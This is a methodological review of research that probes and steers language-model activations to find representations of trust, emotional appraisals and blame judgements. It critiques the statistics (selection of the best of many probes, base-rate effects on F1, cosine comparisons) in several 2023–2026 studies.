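Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Afterwards, Llama classified about half of the reviews as trustworthy and Qwen about 44%. Accuracy rose by 10 points for Llama, 7 for Qwen and only 1.4 for Mistral. Some of what Llama and Qwen learned may simply have been how often to answer "high".

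Yeo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a signal the model already had, because the probes became somewhat more accurate while the same layers remained the most readable. The Llama figures fit this conclusion well. A probe on the original model already classified 66.5% of the reviews correctly, and fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to about that level. Yeo and colleagues do not say whether the fine-tuning data included the reviews used to test the probes. If it did, the probes' improvement means little.

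The nonlinear probes were small neural networks with hidden layers of 64 units, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can. They did better than the linear probes on Qwen, slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. With 280 test reviews, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the linear probes missed much trust information.

The best linear probes were in layer 24 of Llama, layer 25 of Qwen and layer 32 of Mistral, while the best nonlinear probes were in layers 16, 2 and 10 respectively. In Qwen, the best layer went from near the top of the network to near the bottom. These differences are hard to reconcile with trust having a definite location in each model, but they would be expected if chance partly determined which head scored best.

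### The luckiest of a thousand probes

Suppose that half of the 280 test reviews are trustworthy and that a useless probe labels each one by flipping a coin. It will get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{280}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 percentage points. A single useless probe will almost never reach 60%. But the best of 1,000 independent ones will typically land about 3.2 standard deviations above the average:

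$$0.50 + 3.2 \times 0.030 \approx 0.60$$

If a study tests 1,000 heads and reports the best, that result should be about 60% even if no head contains any relevant information. Real heads are not independent, since the heads in a layer all work from the same vectors and their probes will often make mistakes on the same reviews. The effect is like testing fewer than 1,000 heads, so the best result expected by chance is below 60%. However, a useless probe that favours "high" can gain about a percentage point, because slightly more than half of the reviews have that label.

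Llama's 66.5% and Mistral's 66.9% are too high to be due to chance. Qwen's 61.8% is less clearly above chance, and Qwen's head alone would be weak evidence.

Choosing the best-scoring head also exaggerates real signals. If 1,000 independent probes each had a true accuracy of 57%, the best of them would score about 66.5% on a test set of this size. Llama's result shows that trust is readable, but the best head would probably score lower on new reviews.

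The usual remedy is to choose the best performer on one set of examples and score it on another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues did this in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), when they looked for a direction in activations that separates correct from incorrect answers. They chose the layer using 20% of their held-out examples and reported accuracy on the other 80%. Yeo and Jaidka (2023) also set aside validation data for their classifiers. The 2026 study of trust in online reviews describes only a training set and a test set for its probes.

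As a robustness check, Yeo and colleagues also trained probes on the full hidden state of each layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network. This leaves at most 32 probes of each kind to choose from instead of about 1,000, and the best of 32 useless probes should score only about 56% by chance. They report that trust was at least as readable from these states as from single heads. They also report that accuracy peaked between layers 18 and 24 in all three models, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

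### The ranking and the authors' reading of it

To compare trust with other constructs, Yeo and colleagues trained the same kind of probes on the same activations, but with labels for 20 appraisals, eight emotions and the buyers' intentions to recommend the product or buy it again. They again counted ratings of 3 or more as yes, and ranked each construct by its best F1 score over all layers and heads.

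Fairness, certainty, accountability for oneself, goal relevance and joy scored high in all three models. Difficulty, control by circumstances and disgust scored lower. Yeo and colleagues consider the first group central to judging whether someone is trustworthy and the second group less relevant. They interpret the scores to mean that the models most robustly encode the constructs that theory ties most closely to trust.

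Whether the ranking can bear that reading depends on what F1 measures. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true yes cases that the probe finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If buyers rated 60 of 100 reviews as fair, and a probe labels 50 of the 100 as fair and is right about 40 of them, its precision is 40/50, or 0.80. Its recall is 40/60, or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73.

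Now take a classifier that answers yes to everything. It finds every true yes, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the base rate $p$, the share of reviews labelled yes. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which comes to 0.67 if half of the labels are yes, 0.89 if 80% are, and 0.95 if 90% are. A score that would look excellent for a balanced label can be worthless for a lopsided one.

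Some papers avoid part of this problem by computing F1 separately for the yes and no classes and averaging the two. Yeo and colleagues evidently did not do this for their probes, because this average can never exceed accuracy, and Qwen's best trust probe had an F1 of 0.688 with an accuracy of 61.8%.

The trust results show that F1 can be misleading. With 55% of reviews labelled trustworthy, always answering "high" earns an F1 of 0.71. The best linear and nonlinear probes that the paper reports for trust, six in all, have lower F1 scores, between 0.66 and 0.69, even though all six are more accurate than the constant answer.

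### What the base rates predict

The same calculation is possible for most of the appraisals, using the shares of low, medium and high ratings that Yeo and Jaidka published in 2023. They did not give the cutoffs, but *Beyond Text* (Yeo, Furniturewala and Jaidka, 2024) used the same ratings and counted 1 and 2 as low. If the 2023 paper used that cutoff too, the 2026 study counted every medium or high rating as a yes.

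| Appraisal | Probe scores according to Yeo and colleagues | Rated 3 or more (%) | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | high | 84 | 0.91 |
| Goal relevance | high | 67 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | high | 63 | 0.77 |
| Accountability: self | high | about 60 | 0.75 |
| Difficulty | low | 48 | 0.65 |
| Control: circumstances | low | 40 | 0.57 |

Weighted by how common each emotion was, buyers' ratings averaged about 4.0 out of 7 for their own accountability and about 4.1 for other people's. The 4.0 is an estimate because the published row for one's own accountability is incomplete. For other people's accountability, 60% of ratings were 3 or more.

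A program that always answers yes would thus score higher on all four of the "well encoded" appraisals than on either of the "weakly encoded" ones. With six appraisals, this split would happen by coincidence one time in 15, so it doesn't prove that base rates produced the ranking. But base rates would have affected the scores anyway, because F1 depends on the base rate even for informative probes.

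If two equally good probes, one for certainty and one for control by circumstances, each correctly identified 70% of the yes cases and 70% of the no cases, the certainty probe would get an F1 of 0.80 and the other 0.65. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the model encodes certainty better. Always answering yes for certainty would score 0.91, higher than the probe, without distinguishing yes cases from no cases at all.

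Yeo and colleagues plot the F1 scores without showing what a constant answer would score for each construct. Three other appraisals could help test whether the ranking reflects closeness to trust, as they suggest, or base rates: how well the buyer could cope with any bad consequences, whether the situation fitted social norms, and whether it would get better or worse. About three quarters of buyers rated each of these 3 or more, so always answering yes would get an F1 of at least 0.85. The paper's account of how people come to trust a review mentions none of the three. They should therefore score near the top if base rates drive the ranking, but not if closeness to trust does. The paper's discussion does not place them among either the high or the low scorers.

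No comparable shares are available for the emotions. Every participant described one good and one bad experience, so probably about half of the accounts have a joy rating of 3 or more. Always answering yes would then score around 0.67, and a strong score for joy would be hard to attribute to the base rate. Disgust, by contrast, was the main emotion in only 2% of accounts. Even if a fifth of the buyers rated it 3 or more, always answering yes would score just 0.33. Disgust may rank low because people are rarely disgusted by something expensive.

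### Which parts of the ranking might survive

Yeo and Jaidka trained four older language models to sort buyers' ratings into low, medium and high, and the results provide a rough second check. When most ratings fall into one category, a model can score well by always guessing that category. Subtracting the share of the most common category from the best model's accuracy removes much of this advantage.

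| Appraisal | Best accuracy (%) | Most common answer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | 73.5 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| Fairness | 68.2 | 37.0 | 31.2 |
| Difficulty | 70.2 | 52.0 | 18.2 |
| Certainty | 56.4 | 42.0 | 14.4 |
| Control: circumstances | 65.3 | 59.8 | 5.5 |

Goal relevance and fairness stay at the top and control by circumstances stays at the bottom, but certainty drops below difficulty. The test set had only about 140 accounts, so the four-point gap between those two could easily be noise, but these results don't support ranking certainty among the best-encoded appraisals and difficulty among the worst. The models are different and the task is three-way, so these figures can't be used to correct the 2026 ranking. They do suggest that certainty's position in that ranking depends more on its base rate than the positions of fairness and goal relevance do.

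Reporting AUROC, as Armstrong and colleagues do for one of their results, would have avoided most of this problem. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen yes case a higher score than a randomly chosen no case. A useless classifier gets 0.5 whatever the base rate, so AUROC scores for certainty and for control by circumstances would be comparable.

The paper's robustness checks do not rule out base rates as the explanation for the ranking. Yeo and colleagues repeated the ranking with the full hidden states in place of single heads and found much the same order. But they used F1 again with the same labels, and therefore the same base rates. If base rates had produced the first ranking, they would have produced the second one too.

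### Is closeness to trust the explanation?

Even a ranking with a better score would not show that models encode some appraisals well because those appraisals matter for trust. To show this, Yeo and colleagues would have needed to say in advance how closely each construct is tied to trust. They did not, and an explanation that can be adjusted after the results are in would fit almost any ranking. Their background section names fairness, certainty, control and accountability as central to trust. After goal relevance scored high, they counted it among the constructs closest to trust, although it is not on this list. They also described control by circumstances as less relevant after it scored low, even though the list includes control.

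Yeo and colleagues do not report whether the constructs that correlate most strongly with trust were also the easiest to read. They could have tested this directly, because every account in the dataset has a trust rating.

The prompt may also have affected the results. All the probes, including those for fairness and certainty, used activations from a model that was about to answer a question about trust. By the last token, the model has presumably gathered what it needs for that answer, so appraisals that bear on the answer may be easier to read there than they would be after a neutral prompt. The ranking would then describe models judging trustworthiness, and it might change if the prompt asked for a summary of the review. None of the robustness checks used a different prompt. Although nobody had trained the original models on these trust labels, the prompt did ask them about trust, which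 qualifies the paper's description of its trust signals as arising "without explicit supervision".

### Vocabulary and pretraining

The probes may also be detecting only particular words, such as "refund" in the case of fairness. The standard check is to train a classifier on word counts alone and compare its accuracy with that of the probes. *Happy Together* (2019), an earlier attempt to predict appraisals from text, included several such classifiers, which counted single words and phrases of up to four words. Yeo and colleagues report no such baseline. If word counts predicted fairness as well as Llama's activations do, the probes would give no reason to think that Llama encodes anything about fairness beyond vocabulary.

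In the full hidden states, trust was most readable in the middle and late layers, and the study infers that it is a higher-level abstraction and not a matter of individual words. But the study took the activations at the end of the prompt, and the early layers have had little opportunity to carry information there from the review. Even a simple tally of angry words might become readable at that position only in later layers. The results for single heads also fit the inference less neatly, since Qwen's best nonlinear probe was in layer 2.

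Finally, Yeo and colleagues attribute the trust signals to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but they did not test a model that had only been pretrained. The "base model" in their tables is the instruction-tuned model before they fine-tuned it on trust, so the signals could equally have come from instruction tuning. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gives this possibility some support, because it reports structured representations of psychological constructs in large instruction-tuned models but not in base models. That result concerns the geometry of the representations, and a single construct such as trust might still be readable from a base model. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI have released the pretrained versions of these models, so running the same probes on them would be a straightforward test.

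## How appraisals relate to emotions inside a model

The study of online reviews measured a model's activations but never changed them, so it can't show whether a model uses appraisals when it names an emotion. To test this, Tak and colleagues trained probes for emotions and for appraisals, compared the emotion directions with the appraisal directions, and then shifted a model's activations along the appraisal directions to see whether the model would name a different emotion.

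The results mostly match what appraisal theory predicts. But the emotion experiments cover ten models, while the appraisal experiments cover only the smallest of them, Llama 3.2 1B. A model that doesn't derive emotions from appraisals could also produce these results in several ways.

### Naming the emotion

The ten models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each prompt asked which emotion a text implied, gave two solved examples (the birth of a first child for joy, the death of a dog for sadness), and ended with an event description from crowd-enVENT. When Llama 1B could answer with any word, it rarely named the writer's emotion. Tak and colleagues therefore compared only the probabilities of the dataset's 13 emotion labels and took the most probable label as the answer.

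Their filter kept only the texts on which the model and the writer agreed about the emotion, which left few examples of some emotions. The filter is a bigger problem for the appraisal experiments than for the emotion experiments. If a model tends to answer "disgust" when somebody else is to blame, where people would feel anger, the filter removes the texts that would reveal this. In the remaining texts, the appraisals come from the writer, and the writer and the model chose the same emotion, so the links between appraisals and emotions are bound to look fairly human.

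Tak and colleagues did not use the model's errors for a harder test. When a writer felt sad but the model answered "anger", a probe could show whether the activations encode more blame of other people than the writer reported. If they do, the model's appraisals would help explain its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Where the emotion settles

Both the emotion probes and the activation swaps pointed to the middle layers. The swaps replaced activations in five neighbouring layers at once, because swapping fewer layers had less effect in larger models. In Llama 1B, Tak and colleagues also tried swapping one layer and three layers on 200 pairs of texts. Swapping more layers worked better, but swaps of attention outputs still worked best when centred on layer 10. Some of the swaps they counted as failures changed the answer to a related emotion instead of the intended one.

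Two further experiments on Llama 1B point to the same layers. In the first, Tak and colleagues replaced the outputs of parts of the model with zeros or with random numbers of the same overall size. Replacing the attention output at layer 10 clearly reduced accuracy, while replacing attention outputs in later layers hardly affected it. In the second, a control, they kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of the text instead of its emotion, and the last layers mattered most. The middle layers therefore seem to do something that is needed for emotion questions but not for every question in this format.

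Before the middle layers, the emotion is partly present in a form that a linear probe can't decode. A probe with one hidden layer did considerably better than a linear one on the early activations, though both performed best around layer 10.

### Appraisals become readable at the same depth

For appraisals, Tak and colleagues trained a separate regression probe for each dimension at every layer of Llama 1B. Each probe predicted the writer's rating from 1 to 5, and they scored it on held-out texts with $R^2$. This compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average rating $\bar{r}$:

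$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat{r})^2}{\sum (r - \bar{r})^2}$$

If three writers gave ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and a probe predicts 2, 3 and 4, its squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, 3, would give 8, so $R^2$ is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. Always guessing the average scores 0 however lopsided the ratings are, so $R^2$ avoids the base-rate problem that F1 had in the study of reviews.

Like the emotion probes, the appraisal probes did poorly in the early layers, improved up to about layer 10 and then levelled off. If the model worked out the appraisals first and derived the emotion from them, one might expect the appraisals to become readable in earlier layers than the emotion. They didn't, although the two steps could be only a layer apart, or the early appraisals could be in a form that linear probes miss.

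The matching curves could also mean that the appraisal probes are detecting the emotion instead of the appraisals. Proud writers usually rate their event as pleasant and not caused by someone else, so a probe could predict both ratings from an activation that encoded only "pride". Ruling this out requires comparing the probe with a baseline that predicts the average rating for each emotion, which Tak and colleagues do not report. If two angry writers rated other people's responsibility at 5 and 2, only a probe that detected the appraisal itself could predict the difference.

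### Comparing the directions

A probe's weights form a vector, which has a direction, so it is possible to ask whether the direction for an appraisal resembles the direction for an emotion. Tak and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity. For an appraisal's weights $\mathbf{v}_a$ and an emotion's weights $\mathbf{w}_e$, it is

$$\text{sim}(a,e) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_a^\top \mathbf{w}_e}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_e\rVert}$$

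Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1, it is 0.6. Llama 1B's activations have 2,048 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine about 0.02 away from zero ($1/\sqrt{2048}$), so even a modest similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

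Tak and colleagues compared the model's representations of emotions with those of two appraisals, pleasantness and other people's responsibility ("other-agency"). In the early and middle layers, the similarities matched the theory. They were largest in the early layers, started to shrink around layer 10, and were close to zero in the last layer. Tak and colleagues conclude that the model's emotion representations build on appraisals, and that the two become less similar as the later layers specialise in producing an answer.

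The early part of this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the similarity is greatest where the probes perform worst. If both probes were trained on activations that were pure noise, each would fit accidental patterns in the training texts. Angry writers tend to blame others, so the labels for "anger" and "somebody else's responsibility" overlap, and the two probes would fit many of the same patterns. Their directions would then be similar, as the theory predicts, even though the activations contained no information about either. Llama's early activations are not noise, but some of the similarity must come from the ratings. Comparing the cosines with those from a model with random weights would show how much.

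That explanation doesn't apply to the drop towards zero in the last layers, so the drop probably reflects a change in the model. By that point the emotion directions may mostly encode which word to output. The pleasantness probe still works in the last layer, so it must still give joyful texts higher scores than sad ones. Appraisals and emotions are therefore still related there, even though the cosine is close to zero.

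Cosines between probe weights can mislead because they don't account for how much each number in the activation varies. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the first number in the activation ranges from −1 to 1 while the second stays within 0.01 of zero. The probes' predictions never differ by more than 0.2, yet the cosine between their weights is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, as if the probes measured opposite things.

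### Isolating one appraisal

Appraisals are also correlated with one another. Events that people blame on others are usually unpleasant, so the probe direction for other people's responsibility probably also encodes some unpleasantness. If a researcher adds this direction to an activation and the model answers "anger", the unpleasantness could be the reason.

Tak and colleagues dealt with this by removing from each appraisal's direction everything it shares with the others:

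$$\mathbf{z}_a = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{P}_{-a})\,\mathbf{v}_a$$

Here $\mathbf{P}_{-a}$ projects $\mathbf{v}_a$ onto the span of the other appraisal directions, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts this projection from $\mathbf{v}_a$, leaving a vector at right angles to all the other appraisal directions.

With two appraisals in two dimensions, removing the part that one direction shares with the other is easy to do by hand. Suppose the direction for other people's responsibility is (1, 0) and the direction for unpleasantness is (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the shared part is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting this from (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the unpleasantness direction because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.

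Before steering, Tak and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1. In the example, the remainder has length 0.8, so rescaling turns it into (0.8, −0.6). Steering with strength 2 along this direction raises the reading for other people's responsibility by 1.6 and leaves the reading for unpleasantness unchanged.

The method works less well for appraisals that are nearly the same. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.95, the remainder would have a length of only 0.31 before rescaling. The same push of strength 2 would then raise the intended reading by only 0.62, and most of the push would go into whatever distinguishes the two directions, which may be noise. This could be a problem for responsibility, control and fairness, since people's ratings of them tend to be correlated.

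A more basic limitation is that the formula removes other appraisals but not emotions. The isolated direction for other people's responsibility may still overlap with the direction for anger, in which case pushing along it partly pushes towards anger directly. Removing the 13 emotion directions as well would address this. If anger still became more common, later layers would have to be deriving it from the appraisal. Tak and colleagues did not do this, so their steering is a less independent test of the theory than it first appears.

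### What happened when they pushed

In their main steering experiment, Tak and colleagues changed the hidden states at layer 9 of Llama 1B, just before the model's emotion prediction stabilizes. They made the change at increasing strengths and recorded which emotion the model predicted for each text.

| Push at layer 9 | Emotions that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | joy, pride |
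| Less pleasantness | sadness, guilt, anger |
| More responsibility of others | anger |
| Less responsibility of others | guilt |
| More pleasantness, more responsibility of others | joy |
| More pleasantness, less responsibility of others | pride, with no joy left |
| Less pleasantness, more responsibility of others | anger |
| Less pleasantness, less responsibility of others | guilt and fear, with no anger left |

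The paper's chart captions show that pride replaced joy when pleasantness went up and other people's responsibility went down, though the main text gives the impression that both appraisals went up.

The pleasantness results provide little evidence about appraisal theory, because any model that separates good events from bad ones would produce them. The most informative result is that the model answered with pride but not joy. Both emotions are pleasant, so a general push towards "good" can't explain the difference, and pride is the one that people feel about their own achievements. Likewise, among the unpleasant emotions, changing who was responsible moved the answers between anger and guilt.

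The theory doesn't quite predict guilt here, though. Both Roseman's account and Yeo and Ong's pooled data link guilt to holding oneself responsible, which is different from holding nobody else responsible. If the intervention left the model's estimate of the writer's own responsibility unchanged, there is no obvious reason for guilt to rise. Perhaps the model treats "not their fault" as "my fault", or perhaps the intervention changed that estimate too.

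The list of labels also limits what the model could show. Gratitude is the pleasant emotion people most clearly connect with somebody else's responsibility, but it isn't among the 13 labels. The model may have answered "joy" to pleasant events caused by others because no available label fit better.

Tak and colleagues also steered predictability. When they combined it with pleasantness, lowering predictability moved answers from pride to surprise and made fear more common relative to anger. The shift to surprise is natural. If predictability means that the person expected the event, the shift towards fear fits intuition better than it fits the data on people, because expectedness has no clear relation to either fear or anger in the pooled studies.

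The paper shows steering results only for these three appraisals. It introduces the idea with a different example, in which more personal responsibility turns sadness into guilt, but it doesn't show that experiment. The results therefore don't show whether steering goal relevance, control or fairness would change the emotion a model names.

### Why only the middle layers?

The same pushes produced sensible results only in layers 9 to 11. In early layers, a strong push towards pleasantness made joy and pride less common, when it should have made them more common. In late layers, the pushes had little effect.

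According to Tak and colleagues, the middle layers overwrite changes made in earlier layers, and pushes in the last layers fail because the appraisal directions there are at right angles to the emotion directions. This seems plausible, but pushes in the last layers might also fail because activations usually get larger from one layer to the next, so a push of fixed size makes less and less difference.

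Pushing along an emotion's direction, by contrast, failed in the early layers but worked much better after layer 9, provided the push was strong enough. So pushing along appraisal directions could change the answer only while the model was still forming the emotion, whereas pushing along emotion directions could also change it afterwards. This would happen if the model derived emotions from appraisals, but also if appraisals merely accompanied emotions, as Tak and colleagues concede they may. The model's output is an emotion word, so a late push towards that word should work in either case.

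Forcing the answer into 13 labels also makes the strong pushes hard to interpret, because a model will still rank one label highest when its activations have become nonsense. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) moved a model's hidden states along a line between joy and anger and let the model write freely. Three raters, who did not know the direction of the push, all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones became garbled profanity. A test that only compared the probabilities of "joy" and "anger" would have counted both as successes.

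Tak and colleagues recommend checking a steered model on standard language benchmarks, but they did not do so here. They also did not compare their results with steering of the same size in random directions, a control used in work on blame and jealousy.

### Do the results hold in larger models?

The finding that linear probes can detect emotions has held up well. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested it on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. On 80 texts from crowd-enVENT, the probes separated eight emotions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. To check whether the probes were just detecting words like "devastated", Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming one, such as a table set for two beside an urn. AUROC fell to between 0.93 and 0.95 in the 1B models but stayed at 0.98 or above in the larger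 ones. The probes must therefore be detecting more than emotion words.

The depth at which emotions become readable is less stable. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, probed five models with up to 9 billion parameters on several datasets, including crowd-enVENT, and varied the prompt. When Llama 8B got a crowd-enVENT text with no instruction, probe accuracy reached 70% by layer 8 of 32 and barely improved after that. When the prompt asked for the emotion, accuracy kept rising to 81% at layer 15. Tak and colleagues had found the same layers with several prompts, but those prompts all asked for an emotion in different wording. The middle-layer plateau may therefore reflect when a model prepares its answer as much as when it recognises the emotion.

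It is less certain that attention in the middle layers plays a special role. Keeman found that removing attention layer 9 from the instruction-tuned Llama 1B lowered accuracy on the crowd-enVENT texts by 52.5%. In the 8B and 9B models, removing any single attention layer had a much smaller effect on these texts. Maheswaran and Desarkar had little success transferring emotions by swapping attention or feed-forward outputs, even across five layers at a time. Only swapping the full hidden states worked well. Tak and colleagues successfully used attention swaps in larger models, so the disagreement may be due to differences in prompts and datasets, but it is a reason not to treat middle-layer attention as a settled location for emotion.

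Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, also found that later layers matter more. They studied seven models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, to find features that affected which emotion the model named. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the earliest of these features changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while removing those in the final layers changed up to about 80%. They also found that the models separate some emotions less clearly than others. Transplanting the features for disgust into the model's processing of another text often made it answer "anger". Pushing activations along an appraisal direction could likewise produce a neighbouring emotion because the two emotions are entangled in the model, rather than because of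 the appraisal.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what an activation swap transfers. Keeman swapped activations between texts with different emotions, one with emotion words and one without, and reports success in all 17 pairs. Keeman interprets the swap as transferring only a signal that something emotional is happening, after which the model infers the specific emotion from the text it is processing. But the paper defines success inconsistently. Its chart caption counts a swap as successful if the answer moves towards the emotion of the text that supplied the activations. Under that definition, success in all 17 pairs would show that the specific emotion did transfer, as Tak and colleagues had concluded.

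Steering emotions directly also works in larger models. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that stronger steering made the intended emotion more noticeable in the responses of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a module to change the emotion a model perceives in a text while preserving the meaning. The module worked especially well for basic emotions across languages. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) summarises research that found 171 emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its behaviour.

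However, these experiments all steer emotions, and none repeats Tak and colleagues' appraisal steering on a larger model. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a review of research on appraisals in language models, cites only their paper for the finding that intervening on a model's appraisals changes the emotion it infers. It also cautions that finding a representation of emotion in a model doesn't show that it is like a human one.

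The closest evidence from stronger models comes from *CAREBench*, which intervened on appraisals outside the model and compared how the models' ratings and people's ratings changed. For Claude, GPT and Qwen models, these changes correlated moderately to strongly with people's on most appraisals. The Llama model responded more weakly, and a Llama variant specialised for emotion tasks hardly responded at all. The models' emotion predictions followed people's most closely when the intervention concerned relevance or goal conduciveness, and less closely for positive emotions than for negative ones. If sensitivity to appraisals grows with a model's general ability, results from Llama 1B may understate what larger models do. But *CAREBench* did not change any activations, so its models could have reached these answers without internal directions like those Tak and colleagues found.

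## Appraisals in judgements of blame and jealousy

Tak and colleagues steered appraisals in one small model, using labels from people who rated their own experiences. Two studies from 2026 ran similar experiments on larger models, mostly with scenarios in which the researchers controlled who knew about a danger, who was under orders, or who had outdone whom. In principle, this design can separate factors that overlap in real life, as fairness and pleasantness did for the buyers of expensive products.

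One study is about blame, which involves accountability and control. The other is about jealousy, which depends partly on how much something matters to the person, a factor closely related to goal relevance.

### Three people and one artillery strike

During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. Workers are cleaning inside one of them, building A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier under him do. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, and it injures the workers. How responsible is each of the three, and how much should we blame them?

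This example comes from Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, who looked in language models for five dimensions that psychologists use to explain such judgements. Applied to the artillery strike, their definitions give roughly this picture:

| Dimension | What it means | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | acted deliberately | yes | yes | yes |
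| Voluntariness | acted free of orders or pressure | yes | partly: had to strike, but chose the building | no |
| Foreknowledge | knew, or should have known, what could happen | no | yes | yes |
| Controllability | had the practical means to prevent it | yes | yes | doubtful |
| Obligation | had a duty to prevent it | yes | yes | less clear |

Intention here concerns the action, not its outcome. All three acted deliberately, even if none of them wanted to hurt the workers. Controllability also differs from voluntariness, because a soldier under orders may still be physically able to aim elsewhere.

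The dimensions come from three theories. In Bernard Weiner's theory, people first decide whether the person or the situation caused the outcome, then whether the person could have controlled it, and then whether there are mitigating circumstances. Kelly Shaver's theory adds whether the person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted voluntarily, and says that justifications and excuses can reduce the blame. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that people consider a person's reasons if they think the person broke a norm intentionally, but consider whether the person should have and could have prevented it if they think it was unintentional. On this account, obligation and control matter mainly for unintended harm, so the dimensions' effects on blame aren't simply additive.

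Responsibility and blame can differ. The general may be responsible as the commander but deserve little blame, because he didn't know about the workers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a similar difference in language models' answers about patients with unhealthy habits. The models held patients responsible for their behaviour about as much as people did, but they were less willing to say the patients were at fault. Blame also differs from the anger that appraisal theorists study, since people can be angry about the weather, but blame has to be directed at someone. A result about blame is therefore only indirect evidence about anger.

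### How the questions were made

Yu and colleagues wrote 11 scenario templates covering eight types of event, including a traffic accident, a food allergy, a drowning and a military strike. In some templates the people have no special ties, while in others one person supervises another or gives the orders. Most templates without special ties have 64 versions, each about three people. That is the number needed to cover every way of assigning the four combinations of intention and foreknowledge to three people (4 × 4 × 4).

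They added real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote the posts as short neutral stories. All the material exists in English and Chinese.

Two psychologists rated each person's responsibility and blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They agreed on 86.8% of the 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues dropped the rest. That left 7,639 questions, 4,776 about the constructed scenarios and 2,863 about the Reddit stories. The labels for the five dimensions were built into the design of the constructed scenarios, and the two psychologists supplied them for the Reddit stories.

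The design isolates foreknowledge better than obligation or voluntariness. Foreknowledge varies within all 11 templates, but the other two depend on the person's role in every template. For example, a parent always has a duty to supervise the child. A probe that only detects supervisors and commanders could therefore be mistaken for a probe of obligation.

### Reading the five dimensions

The researchers probed five models: Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and the 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model reasoned step by step before answering. The probes used the activation from which the model produced the answer word.

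Yu and colleagues scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the recall for yes cases and the recall for no cases:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall}_{\text{yes}} + \text{recall}_{\text{no}}}{2}$$

About 71% of the questions concern someone who acted intentionally, but a probe that always predicts "yes" would score only (1 + 0)/2, or 50%. This scoring method avoids the base-rate problem that made the ranking of appraisals in online reviews hard to interpret.

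For the constructed scenarios, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on the eighth. The probe tested on the military strike had no military strikes in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by relying on details about shells and buildings. They split the Reddit stories at random, so the same kinds of story could appear in both training and testing. The published scores combine both tests, so they partly reflect performance on familiar kinds of story.

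The probes detected intention and obligation most easily, approaching 90% in Llama 8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied more from model to model. The probes generally improved from the early to the middle layers.

To check whether the probes merely detect what the model has just written, such as "the general did not know", Yu and colleagues also probed the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Averaged over models, dimensions and layers, balanced accuracy was 73.8% at the end of the prompt and 71.1% at the answer, so the information is available before the reasoning begins.

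### What the controls rule out

The first control trained probes on shuffled labels, and they scored near 50%, as they should. This control is easy to pass because when each example's label is random, nothing a probe learns from the labels can help on new texts, whatever the activations contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a harder control, which gives each word a random label and keeps it the same throughout. A probe can learn these labels by memorising words, so its score on them shows how much of the real result could come from memorisation.

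Word counts are usually a harder baseline to beat than shuffled labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels and 54.6% for a word-count classifier. The probe far outperformed the shuffled-label baseline, but its smaller lead over word counts suggests that much of its success could come from vocabulary. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) even found that word counts were better than activations at predicting how well a medical claim was supported, and that adding the activations helped in none of 22 models.

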